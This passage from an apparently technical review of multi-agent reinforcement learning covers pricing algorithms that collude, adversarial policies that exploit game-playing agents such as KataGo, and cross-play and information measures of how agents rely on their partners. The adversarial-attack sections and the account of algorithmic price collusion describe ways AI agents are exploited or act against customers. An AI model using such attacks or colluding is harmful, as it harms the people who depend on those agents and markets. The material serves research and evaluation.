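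Given the later results, a price that drops after an undercut and then recovers is not enough to establish punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend pairing the algorithm with unfamiliar rivals, forcing prices up as well as down, and calculating how much the best deviation would earn. Records of market prices cannot replace these checks, because they show only how one group of algorithms behaved together.

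If high prices depend on a particular pairing, an authority could also try to disrupt it, for instance by encouraging new firms to enter. This should work against frozen policies, but algorithms that keep learning can coordinate again. In one of Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain dropped below 60%, still well above the competitive level. The case for monitoring prices does not depend on whether punishment keeps them high, because customers pay the higher price either way.

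Eschenbaum and colleagues would focus on how firms design their algorithms. Policies trained separately failed when paired unless they had the same restricted view of the market, so firms might achieve high prices by coordinating on such a design. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. They treated the choice of settings as a game between two designers, each picking a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning agent. They simulated all one million combinations of settings and found only one in which neither designer could do better by changing only their own settings. That combination produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level.

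Carissimo and colleagues therefore regard steady high prices as possible evidence that designers chose their settings jointly. But they counted the profits earned during learning, when random prices are costly. A firm can avoid that cost by training its agent in a simulation first, as Eschenbaum and colleagues expect firms to do. The proposed test also assumes Q-learning, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, found little evidence that firms commonly use it for pricing.

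Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software. Prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. This suggests that the software affected competition, but it does not show whether the software punished undercutting or had adapted to one rival.

People can also interfere with an algorithm that colludes well by itself. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, 300 participants ran firms in five repeated games. One group could let the punishing agent set their prices, another could take its advice, and a third had no algorithm. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the third group. Participants often overrode the algorithm's advice or undercut its price.

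### Adversarial policies

Two firms in a market can both benefit from leaving a habit undisturbed, but an opponent in a zero-sum game gains by finding a habit it can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to do this in games between simulated robots. They call the trained opponent the adversary and the agent it attacks the victim.

The victims had trained through self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary then trained for 20 million steps against a frozen victim. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network. It could influence the victim only by moving its own body.

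In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner, without retraining the runner, by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99%. The runner was therefore able to run past a body on the ground, and had fallen in the earlier games because it saw the adversary there.

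The runner had learned to respond to an opponent's posture in ways that helped against normal blockers but hurt against this one. Hiding the opponent removed both effects. A perfect reasoner, by contrast, would never expect to do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever did not help.

Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result. The adversary must have found particular movements that disrupted the runner. The victims beat a range of normal opponents, so they had not adapted to a single one as the pricing agents had, but they did depend on their opponents moving roughly as trained opponents do.

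The attack had limits. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the adversary could not lie down without losing, so it learned to kneel in the centre. One of the three victims fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The adversary also did much worse when the players had four-legged bodies, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is harder to confuse when the adversary controls fewer of the victim's observations.

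Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A runner that trained against both did better, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as before. But they had to physically trip the runner, so the retraining may have removed the original confusion.

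### Go programs

Go provides a harder test, because the best programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet amateur players could beat the adversary. The adversary beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The same strategy worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it.

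An agent's loss to one adversary is only a lower bound on how badly it can lose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best response exactly because their setting had only 225 states. Go has around 10¹⁷² positions, too many for this calculation, so a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and found that newly trained adversaries could overcome all of them. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, which cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but further training of that adversary raised it back to 92%. Tseng and colleagues also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against improving adversaries. The final version beat all the earlier ones, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute as that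 version won 81% of games against it. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

Each defence protected the program mainly against the attacks it had seen. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and reasoning has little reason to explore positions that both misjudge. They reached this view partly by ruling out the network type as the cause, and did not test it directly. The opponent can't be hidden from the program here, because its stones are part of the position.

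More recent work has widened the search for such weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which an agent plays badly. It does not need to train a new adversary for that agent, which makes weaknesses easier to find, but it does not repair them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) extends adversarial training to games with shared interests, where an adversary could otherwise make its partner fail by sabotaging the task. The method requires every adversary to play in a way that would be optimal with some possible partner. It improved robustness in several cooperative and mixed games but does not guarantee that an agent will withstand an adversary trained against it later.

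## Tests that change the co-player

In an adversarial test, researchers search for the opponent that an agent handles worst. More often, they use a simpler test: they switch learning off and pair the agent with co-players it did not train with. If the agent's score falls, it may have relied on its old co-players, but the new ones may also have led it into situations it never practised. The score alone does not separate the two causes.

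### Why a self-play score hides the dependence

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average return when policy π₁ plays with policy π₂. Self-play training adjusts both policies to raise J(π₁, π₂), and a self-play test measures the same quantity. More test games make the estimate more precise but give no information about J(π₁, π₂′), the average return with a different partner π₂′.

In the example with an 80% cue and a 95% expert, an agent that always copies the expert scores almost the same as one that switches to its cue after three errors in a row. Testing with the expert therefore can't distinguish the two agents, although the second would do far better with an anti-expert.

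In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who don't test agents with new co-players may mistake the agents' growing overfitting to one another for progress.

### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a measure called joint policy correlation in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. Each entry in the resulting matrix is the two players' combined return, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. The experiments that re-matched frozen pricing agents use the same design.

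If D̄ is the average of the diagonal entries and Ō the average of the rest, the proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō)/D̄

Suppose three training runs, A, B and C, produce these returns:

| | Second player from A | Second player from B | Second player from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player from A | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| First player from B | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| First player from C | 3 | 5 | 18 |

Here D̄ is (20 + 22 + 18)/3 = 20 and Ō is (18 + 2 + 16 + 4 + 3 + 5)/6 = 8, so the loss is 12/20, or 60%. Most of this loss comes from pairings with C, while players from A and B earn 17 together on average. The matrix alone does not show whether A and B both learned the task well or happened on the same convention.

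Lanctot and colleagues found large losses in laser tag, a grid game in which a player earns a point by hitting the other player twice with a light beam. The loss was 34.2% on the smallest map, just over 60% on a larger one and 71.7% on the largest. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, so players saw the smallest share of the map on the largest one.

Two other games showed almost no loss, with 0.3% in a game where the players collected apples and 2.2% in one where both earned a point once both had reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games did not require coordination. The second game also shows that a shared reward does not by itself make agents depend on each other's habits.

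The combined return is always zero in a zero-sum game, so Lanctot and colleagues give each player a separate matrix in such games. The number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of players. Five training runs of a four-player game provide 5⁴ = 625 possible teams, only five of which trained together, so researchers may have to test a sample.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to the card game Hanabi. They started with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), Hu and Foerster's learning method. They also tested it with Other-Play, their colour-swapping method, and with an extra task of predicting whether a card is playable. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pairing play 10,000 games.

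| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by only 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Leaving out a single agent raised one of the averages by more than three points, much as leaving out run C would in the example above.

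An agent that scores well in cross-play can still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but it scored 9.15 with people, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent scored 15.75 with people, and its teams lost all their lives in 45% of games. Agents that share a training method may also share habits that people lack. Hu and colleagues therefore treat good cross-play as a necessary condition for playing well with people and as an easy first check.

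In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a standard test with partners that imitate people. They trained the partners on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. Imitation alone produced fragile players, whose two-player teams scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games. Adding reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the human style, cut this to 0.1% or less. The finished two-player partners chose the person's move in 63% of held-out cases and ranked it among their four most likely moves in 95%.

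The partners stay on the organisers' server, so nobody can train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a model of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of a small set of human games | 2.12 | 0 |
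| The human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents to take hints literally, and it came first in the challenge without using any human data. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with various self-play agents and their earlier versions. The Other-Play agent often played well, but its team sometimes lost all its lives, which the challenge scores as 0. As a result, its median score was five points above its mean.

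DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that newer models have far surpassed, scored 5.43 in the two-player game, and 9.91 when the prompt described the site's conventions. In the three-player game it had the highest score, 14.62, but it played only 100 games and Off-Belief Learning did not take part.

These scores measure how well an agent fits in with one community, because all the human games came from players who share the same conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that the partners still need to be checked against real people.

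People also score lower with unfamiliar partners, so a perfect score is too strict a standard for reinforcement learning policies. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and human experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience played with a wide range of people. Random usernames and delays before each move hid which players were machines. Both agents outscored the experts overall, although the experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts.

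### Held-out groups in Melting Pot

Melting Pot extends the test to groups of up to 16 players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) splits each test into a substrate, which is the physical world and its rules, and a background population, which is a set of co-players. Designers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test and cannot learn during it. The first version had over 80 test scenarios, and the 2022 version has over 250, in more than 50 substrates.

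The score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the background players. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority, so the test can show whether they notice and adopt a local convention.

A third mode fills every player slot with a copy of the same policy. In a substrate called Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A policy that only harvests may do well among cleaners but badly among copies of itself. This mode includes no unfamiliar players, so it does not test whether an agent can cope with them.

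Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own. Their test protocol also penalises a fixed division of labour. It draws the tested agents independently, so a group of specialists may end up with two agents for one job and none for another.

Agents can encounter unfamiliar situations even in a familiar substrate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained together will do well only if they have explored behaviour similar to the background players'.

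### Overcooked with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents that coordinate well with each other also coordinate well with people. They used five kitchens in a research version of Overcooked, where each soup takes three onions and earns the two players a shared reward of 20.

They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. A network trained to imitate one set served as the human-like test partner, and a network trained to imitate the other became a training partner for a "human-aware" agent. The remaining agents trained only with other agents, through self-play or in a population.

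The self-play and population agents did very well with their own kind and much worse with the human-like partner. To estimate how much of this drop was due to the partner's limitations, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with that partner. It scored far higher than the self-play agents did, so the partner's limitations explained only part of the drop. The human-aware agent came closer to the specially trained agent's score.

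A study with 60 people gave a weaker version of the same result. The human-aware agent did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if their partner would go round in a particular direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

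The people learned to work around such habits. For example, they kept out of the way of one self-play agent that always carried soup along the same path, even when its partner was blocking it. Human partners can therefore hide a failure by adapting to it, which the imitation model could not do.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two of these kitchens. The best agent had trained with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but never in the two used for the test. It still outscored agents that had trained in those two.

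### Unfamiliar states as a rival explanation

Carroll and colleagues considered another possible reason for the human-aware agent's success. Their imitation model acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposed the human-aware agent to more situations. That variety might have helped even if the model had not resembled people.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of such variety is the main reason agents fail with new partners in the original Overcooked. They first illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of its two bulbs, the odd-numbered bulb for one animal and the even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and can always guess the animal correctly from whether its number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers.

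Agents that trained in pairs failed with new partners. Each Alice had come to favour one button, so her Bob had not learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. Wider experience was therefore enough to fix the failure, even though it looks like a clash of conventions.

To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let ten agents play with one another and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained in self-play from randomly chosen saved states, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. The agents never trained with one another, but they trained in situations the other agents had created.

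| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play after varied starts | Cross-play after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in the three kitchens where it had been poor, which is good evidence that unfamiliar states caused much of the original loss. But agents still scored about a quarter less in cross-play than in self-play in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so unfamiliar states do not explain the whole loss.

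Besides filling gaps in the agents' experience, the varied starts may have weakened each agent's own convention. An agent that has to continue from a saved state in which two players are halfway round the ring, in the direction another pair prefers, may learn to move in either direction. The saved states also came from the same group of agents that later took part in cross-play, so they prepared each agent for those particular partners.

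An experiment by Carroll and colleagues suggests that reliance on a partner can cause failure even when unfamiliar states are not the problem. They tested a planner that recomputed a near-optimal joint plan after every move, so it could handle any state. It still did badly with the human-like partner, partly because its plans were based on a partner that moved quickly and efficiently, and this one was slower. When the researchers gave the planner the partner's actual policy, its score rose substantially. They could run this test in only two kitchens because planning required so much computation.

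Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in a game where two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals. They tested every combination of familiar or new goal positions and familiar or new partners. Agents that had trained through self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but they had still formed conventions, and their scores dropped with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

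Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination, because every player sees the whole kitchen and most kitchens have few good strategies. Their version, OvercookedV2, limits how far agents can see and shows the current recipe to only one of them. In one task, agents told each other the recipe by placing an ingredient on a counter, but the meaning of this signal differed between pairs. The agents scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, where they often delivered the wrong dish. Varying how episodes started raised the cross-play score only to −17.

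Another task let agents infer the recipe from the ingredients their partner put in the pot. Varied starts raised the cross-play score in this task from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. This is probably because an ingredient in the pot is evidence about the recipe, rather than an arbitrary signal like an ingredient on the counter. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* also supports the redesign by separately measuring how agents use hidden facts about the kitchen and how they use their teammates' private information.

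### Separating the two causes

A new partner can make an agent fail in two ways. The partner may lead the agent into a state it never learned to handle. Or it may respond differently in a familiar state, so the agent's usual action is no longer right. For example, a robot that learned to go first through a doorway will collide with another robot that also goes first, even if both have been in those positions thousands of times.

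Researchers can separate the two by changing the partner and the starting states independently.

| | Familiar starting states | Unfamiliar starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Normal score | A fall suggests too little experience of these states |
| New partner | A fall suggests reliance on the old partner | Either cause could explain a fall |

To test the top right cell (original partner, new states), researchers can record states from failed games with a new partner and then start the original pair from those states. If the original pair recovers, the states were probably not the problem. The bottom left cell (new partner, familiar states) is harder to test because a new partner's actions soon lead to new states. The first few actions are therefore the most informative, unless the partner has no effect on anything the agent needs.

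Another method is to compare what several policies would do in the same state. Zhang and colleagues pooled states from the self-play games of eight agents and recorded how likely each agent was to take each action. In one state, where an agent stands below a pot with an onion, some agents moved left and others turned towards the pot. The agents' habits differ here, but some of the pooled states may have been unfamiliar to some of the agents. The comparison also doesn't show whether the disagreement lowers reward.

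Shih and colleagues' distinction between rules and conventions helps to interpret such disagreements. If only one action is good, a disagreement suggests that one of the agents has not learned the task. If several actions are good, it may only reflect different conventions.

The same method can show whether an agent adjusts to its partner. In one state, the best agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred to finish filling the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The visible state was the same, so the agent must have used its memory of its partner's earlier behaviour.

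Varying only the partner's reliability gives the clearest result. In the task with a cue and a partner who chooses left or right, an agent can see only four combinations of cue and choice, and all four occur in training. Making the partner less reliable changes how often each combination occurs and which answer is correct, but it introduces no new combinations.

In a game like GoalCycle3D, researchers could replay a recording of an expert after changing the hidden order of the spheres. The agent would see the same movements in the same world, but copying them would no longer lead to reward. The anti-expert experiment comes close to this, since the partner still moved between spheres and the agent followed it skilfully. Both designs still leave some unfamiliarity, because an agent trained only with experts has not experienced a long run of penalties beside a partner.

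### What different partners reveal

The choice of partner determines which explanations a test can rule out. Suppose one agent always copies its partner and another always uses its cue. A third copies the expert, but any other partner disrupts its behaviour so much that it guesses.

| Agent | With the expert | With a random partner | With an anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its partner | 95% | 50% | 5% |
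| Uses its own cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses with unfamiliar partners | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Pairing an agent with a random partner shows whether it can manage without useful guidance, but if it fails, the test can't show whether it was copying its partner or was confused. A partner that is reliably wrong can help distinguish the two, because a confused agent should do no worse than chance. If the agent scores well below chance, it is still responding to its partner, and the response is now harmful. In a cooperative game, researchers also need to know how much a well-prepared agent could score with the same partner.

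Scripted partners let researchers change one trait at a time, such as speed, accuracy or direction of travel, and repeat the test exactly. They work well for finding out what an agent depends on, but they reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought to test. Independently trained partners can expose conventions nobody anticipated, although they may share habits that come from their training method.

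People have preferences that a partner trained for reward would never show. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person playing Overcooked dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An agent trained only with partners who made onion soup disrupts the person's plan.

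## Tests that measure reliance directly

Pairing an agent with a new partner reveals its reliance only if the new partner differs in the behaviour the agent relies on. Researchers can also measure what an agent's actions depend on while it still plays with its original partner. They can calculate this from records of play, change the partner's actions and observe how the agent responds, or examine the agent's network.

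### Mutual information

The entropy of a variable, H(X), measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is zero when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much information Y adds about X when Z is already known.

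The left-or-right task shows why the calculation has to take the expert's choice into account. The agent's own cue is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%, so the two agree 77% of the time. An agent that always copies the expert ignores its cue, but its actions still share 0.22 bits of information with the cue because the cue and the expert both tend to be right. The shared information falls to zero when the calculation includes the expert's choice.

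| Information shared with the agent's action | Agent that copies | Agent that uses its cue |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 1 bit | 0.22 bits |
| Cue | 0.22 bits | 1 bit |
| Expert's choice, given the cue | 0.78 bits | 0 |
| Cue, given the expert's choice | 0 | 0.78 bits |

Tessera and colleagues measured how much information agents' actions in the prediction game shared with their observations and with their memory. At each step an agent chooses one of four actions and makes three predictions with four options each, so the maximum is 8 bits. Both values were low for teams that had learned together and significantly higher for agents that had learned beside scripted players, whose cycles they had to observe.

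Mutual information can miss an agent's reliance on others. The mutual information I(X; A) between an agent's actions A and any variable X cannot exceed the entropy of those actions, H(A). If the agent always acts the same way, both are zero. For example, a robot that always goes first through a doorway shares no information with the other robot's behaviour, yet it collides as soon as the other robot stops waiting. A low value therefore shows that an agent is not responding to what it sees, which could be because of a convention or because one action is always best for the task.

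### Six diagnostics

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* combines six measures to test whether agents in popular benchmarks use memory and respond to one another. In the formulas below, j is the agent under study and i is a teammate. O is an agent's current observation, A is its action, M is its memory, and τ is its history of observations and actions up to the previous step.

The first measure is the gain in average return from giving agents memory:

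J(π with memory) − J(π without memory)

The next two concern a single agent. Observation–action relevance is the share of the uncertainty about an agent's action that its current observation removes. History–action relevance is the share of the remaining uncertainty that its memory removes:

I(O_j; A_j) / H(A_j)

I(M_j; A_j | O_j) / H(A_j | O_j)

The other three concern pairs of agents. Private information flow measures whether a teammate's history and current observation help to predict the agent's action, for someone who already knows everything the agent itself has seen and done:

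I(τ_i, O_i; A_j | τ_j, O_j) / H(A_j | τ_j, O_j)

Action–action coupling measures whether two agents' actions at the same step go together more than their current observations explain:

I(A_i; A_j | O_i, O_j) / H(A_j | O_i, O_j)

Directed action information measures whether a teammate's past helps to predict the agent's next action beyond what the agent's own past predicts. It adds up the contributions from every step of an episode:

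Σ_t I(τ_i; A_j | τ_j) / Σ_t H(A_j | τ_j)

Dividing by the entropy puts most scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the result is undefined if the agent's actions never vary. This happened with several of the simulated robots in MABrax.

Estimates from a limited number of games can be above zero even when two variables are independent. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated each measure. They counted a property as present if the original estimate was higher than the average from the shuffled data. For memory, they also required the return to be higher by a statistically significant amount.

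### The audit of 37 scenarios

The researchers trained agents with and without memory, using two multi-agent versions of PPO, IPPO and MAPPO. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

| Benchmark (number of scenarios) | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, small games of movement and signalling (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
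| SMAX, original StarCraft-style maps (9) | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, redesigned maps (3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax (5) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked (5) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 (11) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All (37) | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory improved returns in fewer than half of the 37 scenarios, although history–action relevance was above its baseline in all of them. The researchers conclude that agents often keep track of the past without gaining anything from it. In ten scenarios, the researchers detected influence over time but no same-step coupling.

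Across the three MPE games, the measures appeared to depend on how the task distributes information. In Speaker-Listener, only a stationary speaker knows where the listener should go, and it can communicate only through a narrow channel. Directed action information was highest in this game, rising above 0.15. It stayed low in Simple Reference, where a wide channel lets two agents tell each other their goals at every step. In Simple Spread, where agents cannot send messages and must avoid choosing the same landmark, it was about 0.12, and private information flow was higher than in the other two games.

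A larger comparison is between the original Overcooked and OvercookedV2, a redesign that hides some facts from one of the players. The share of scenarios with private information flow rose from 20% in the original to 82% in the redesign, and the share with influence over time rose from 40% to 100%. The researchers take the first increase as validation of the measure, because it matches what the designers of OvercookedV2 intended.

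Some of the increase may come from how passes were counted. A scenario passed if any of its training methods scored high enough. The original game had two methods, IPPO with and without memory, while OvercookedV2 also had two versions of MAPPO, which gave each scenario twice as many chances to pass. The threshold was also low. An estimate of only symmetrical noise would exceed its average about half the time, and at least one of four independent estimates would do so 15 times in 16. The 11 newer scenarios also include the original five kitchens, and at least three of these must be among the nine that passed, since only six layouts are new.

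### Why private information flow should be zero

A more basic problem with private information flow is that the measure treats everything in an agent's observations as already known, even though the agent learns about its partner through those observations.

An agent that copies an expert depends completely on its partner, but its private information flow is zero. The same is true of a car driver who brakes because the van in the next lane has stopped. The van driver can see the pedestrian, but this private view affects the car driver only through the van's visible movement. If an observer already knows that the car driver saw the van stop, also knowing what the van driver saw does not help predict what the car driver will do.

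This holds for any team whose members act separately. Agent j chooses its action from its memory and current observation, and may add some randomness of its own. Once the memory and observation are known, only that randomness is uncertain, and a teammate's experience gives no information about it. With full histories, private information flow is therefore exactly zero.

The audit had to approximate these histories, using the network's memory for agents that have one and a short window of recent steps for the others. The true value is still zero in both cases, because agents with memory act only on that memory and their current observation, and the others act only on their current observation. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* lists the estimates for each scenario in its appendices without explaining why they are above zero, but it warns that its estimators are biased when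 data are limited, especially with long histories.

This bias is the most likely explanation. The estimators search the data for moments when the known variables had similar values. If those variables include a memory of 128 numbers, few moments are closely alike, so the estimators cannot fully account for the information the agent had. The teammate's data then help predict the agent's action because they are correlated with the information the estimators missed.

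The audit's own figures show that its estimation errors can be larger than some of the quantities it measures. A memoryless agent cannot use its history, so its true history–action relevance must be zero. In the five original Overcooked kitchens, however, the estimates for memoryless agents ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four of the kitchens they were higher than those for agents with memory. These errors exceed the estimates of private information flow in the same kitchens, which were between 0.01 and 0.08.

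Comparison with shuffled data does not solve this problem, because shuffling an agent's actions breaks their link to its own observations as well as to its teammate. The baseline therefore gives the estimator's output when actions depend on nothing. A better baseline would redraw each action from the agent's policy, given the same memory and observation. This would preserve the action's dependence on that memory and observation, so any nonzero estimate would be error.

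The rise between the two versions of Overcooked may reflect a stronger correlation between players' private facts and their partners' actions in OvercookedV2. But it is not evidence that information reached an agent other than through its own observations.

Action–action coupling has a similar limitation because its true value is zero for memoryless agents that act separately. It can be above zero for agents with memory, for example if two agents remember whose turn it is.

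Directed action information is better suited to detecting that one agent responds to another, because it does not condition on the agent's latest observation. If a partner's last move changes what the agent sees and then does, the measure can detect that influence. However, it can also be above zero when neither agent responds to the other. For example, if two drivers approach a red light and the one ahead sees it first, that driver's braking predicts that the second will brake, even if the second responds only to the light. The measure can also miss lasting effects. If an agent repeats a route it learned from an expert, its own past already largely predicts its actions, so the expert's past adds little information.

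### Changing the partner's action

These measures are ambiguous because they are based on correlations. A tester with access to the policy can instead change only the partner's action and compare the learner's action probabilities before and after.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this. Let b be the partner's action, o the rest of the learner's observation and m the learner's memory. The partner's influence is

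D_KL[ π(a | o, m, b) ‖ Σ_b′ p(b′ | o, m) · π(a | o, m, b′) ]

The first term is the learner's policy after the partner's real action. The second is its average policy over all the actions the partner could have taken, weighted by how likely each one was. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ_a P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

It is zero if the two are identical, which means that the partner's action made no difference.

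Suppose the cue points left in the left-or-right task. The expert then chooses left 77% of the time, and so does an agent that copies it. When the expert chooses left, the copying agent always goes left, so the influence is log₂(1/0.77) = 0.38 bits. When the expert chooses right, the influence is log₂(1/0.23) = 2.12 bits. The average influence is 0.78 bits, the same as the conditional mutual information in the earlier table. Jaques and colleagues prove that these two quantities are equal. For an agent that uses only its cue, the influence is always zero.

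The formula's weights can hide reliance on a very predictable partner. If the partner always does the same thing in a given situation, its real action is also its average action, so the measured influence is zero however closely the learner follows it. A tester can avoid this by giving every possible action equal weight, or by comparing the learner's responses to two actions directly. This matters in cases like Pong, where the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height. Recorded games rarely show which of them the agent follows, but a tester can check by moving the paddle and leaving the ball where it is.

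The learner's memory has to stay fixed too. An earlier event may have affected both the partner's current action and the learner's memory. Otherwise, the learner might seem to react to the partner when it is reacting to that event. With a recurrent network, the tester can save the memory just before a decision and rerun the step from that saved memory with different partner actions.

Jaques and colleagues used influence as an extra reward during training, but their results show that it can also detect reliance. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, one agent had learned to move only when it was going after an apple. At one step, it moved towards an apple that a second agent could not see, and the second agent's action probabilities changed sharply because the movement was a sign that an apple was there. The influence measure identified this step, at which the second agent used its partner's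 behaviour in place of seeing the apple itself.

Such moments are rare. In a related experiment where agents sent each other messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. An average over a whole game can therefore make an agent look almost independent even if it relies on its partner for a few important decisions.

Influence also does not show whether the reliance is a mistake. A driver who sensibly brakes when a van stops would be strongly influenced by the van. Across 100 training set-ups, agents that were more strongly influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, another apple-gathering game.

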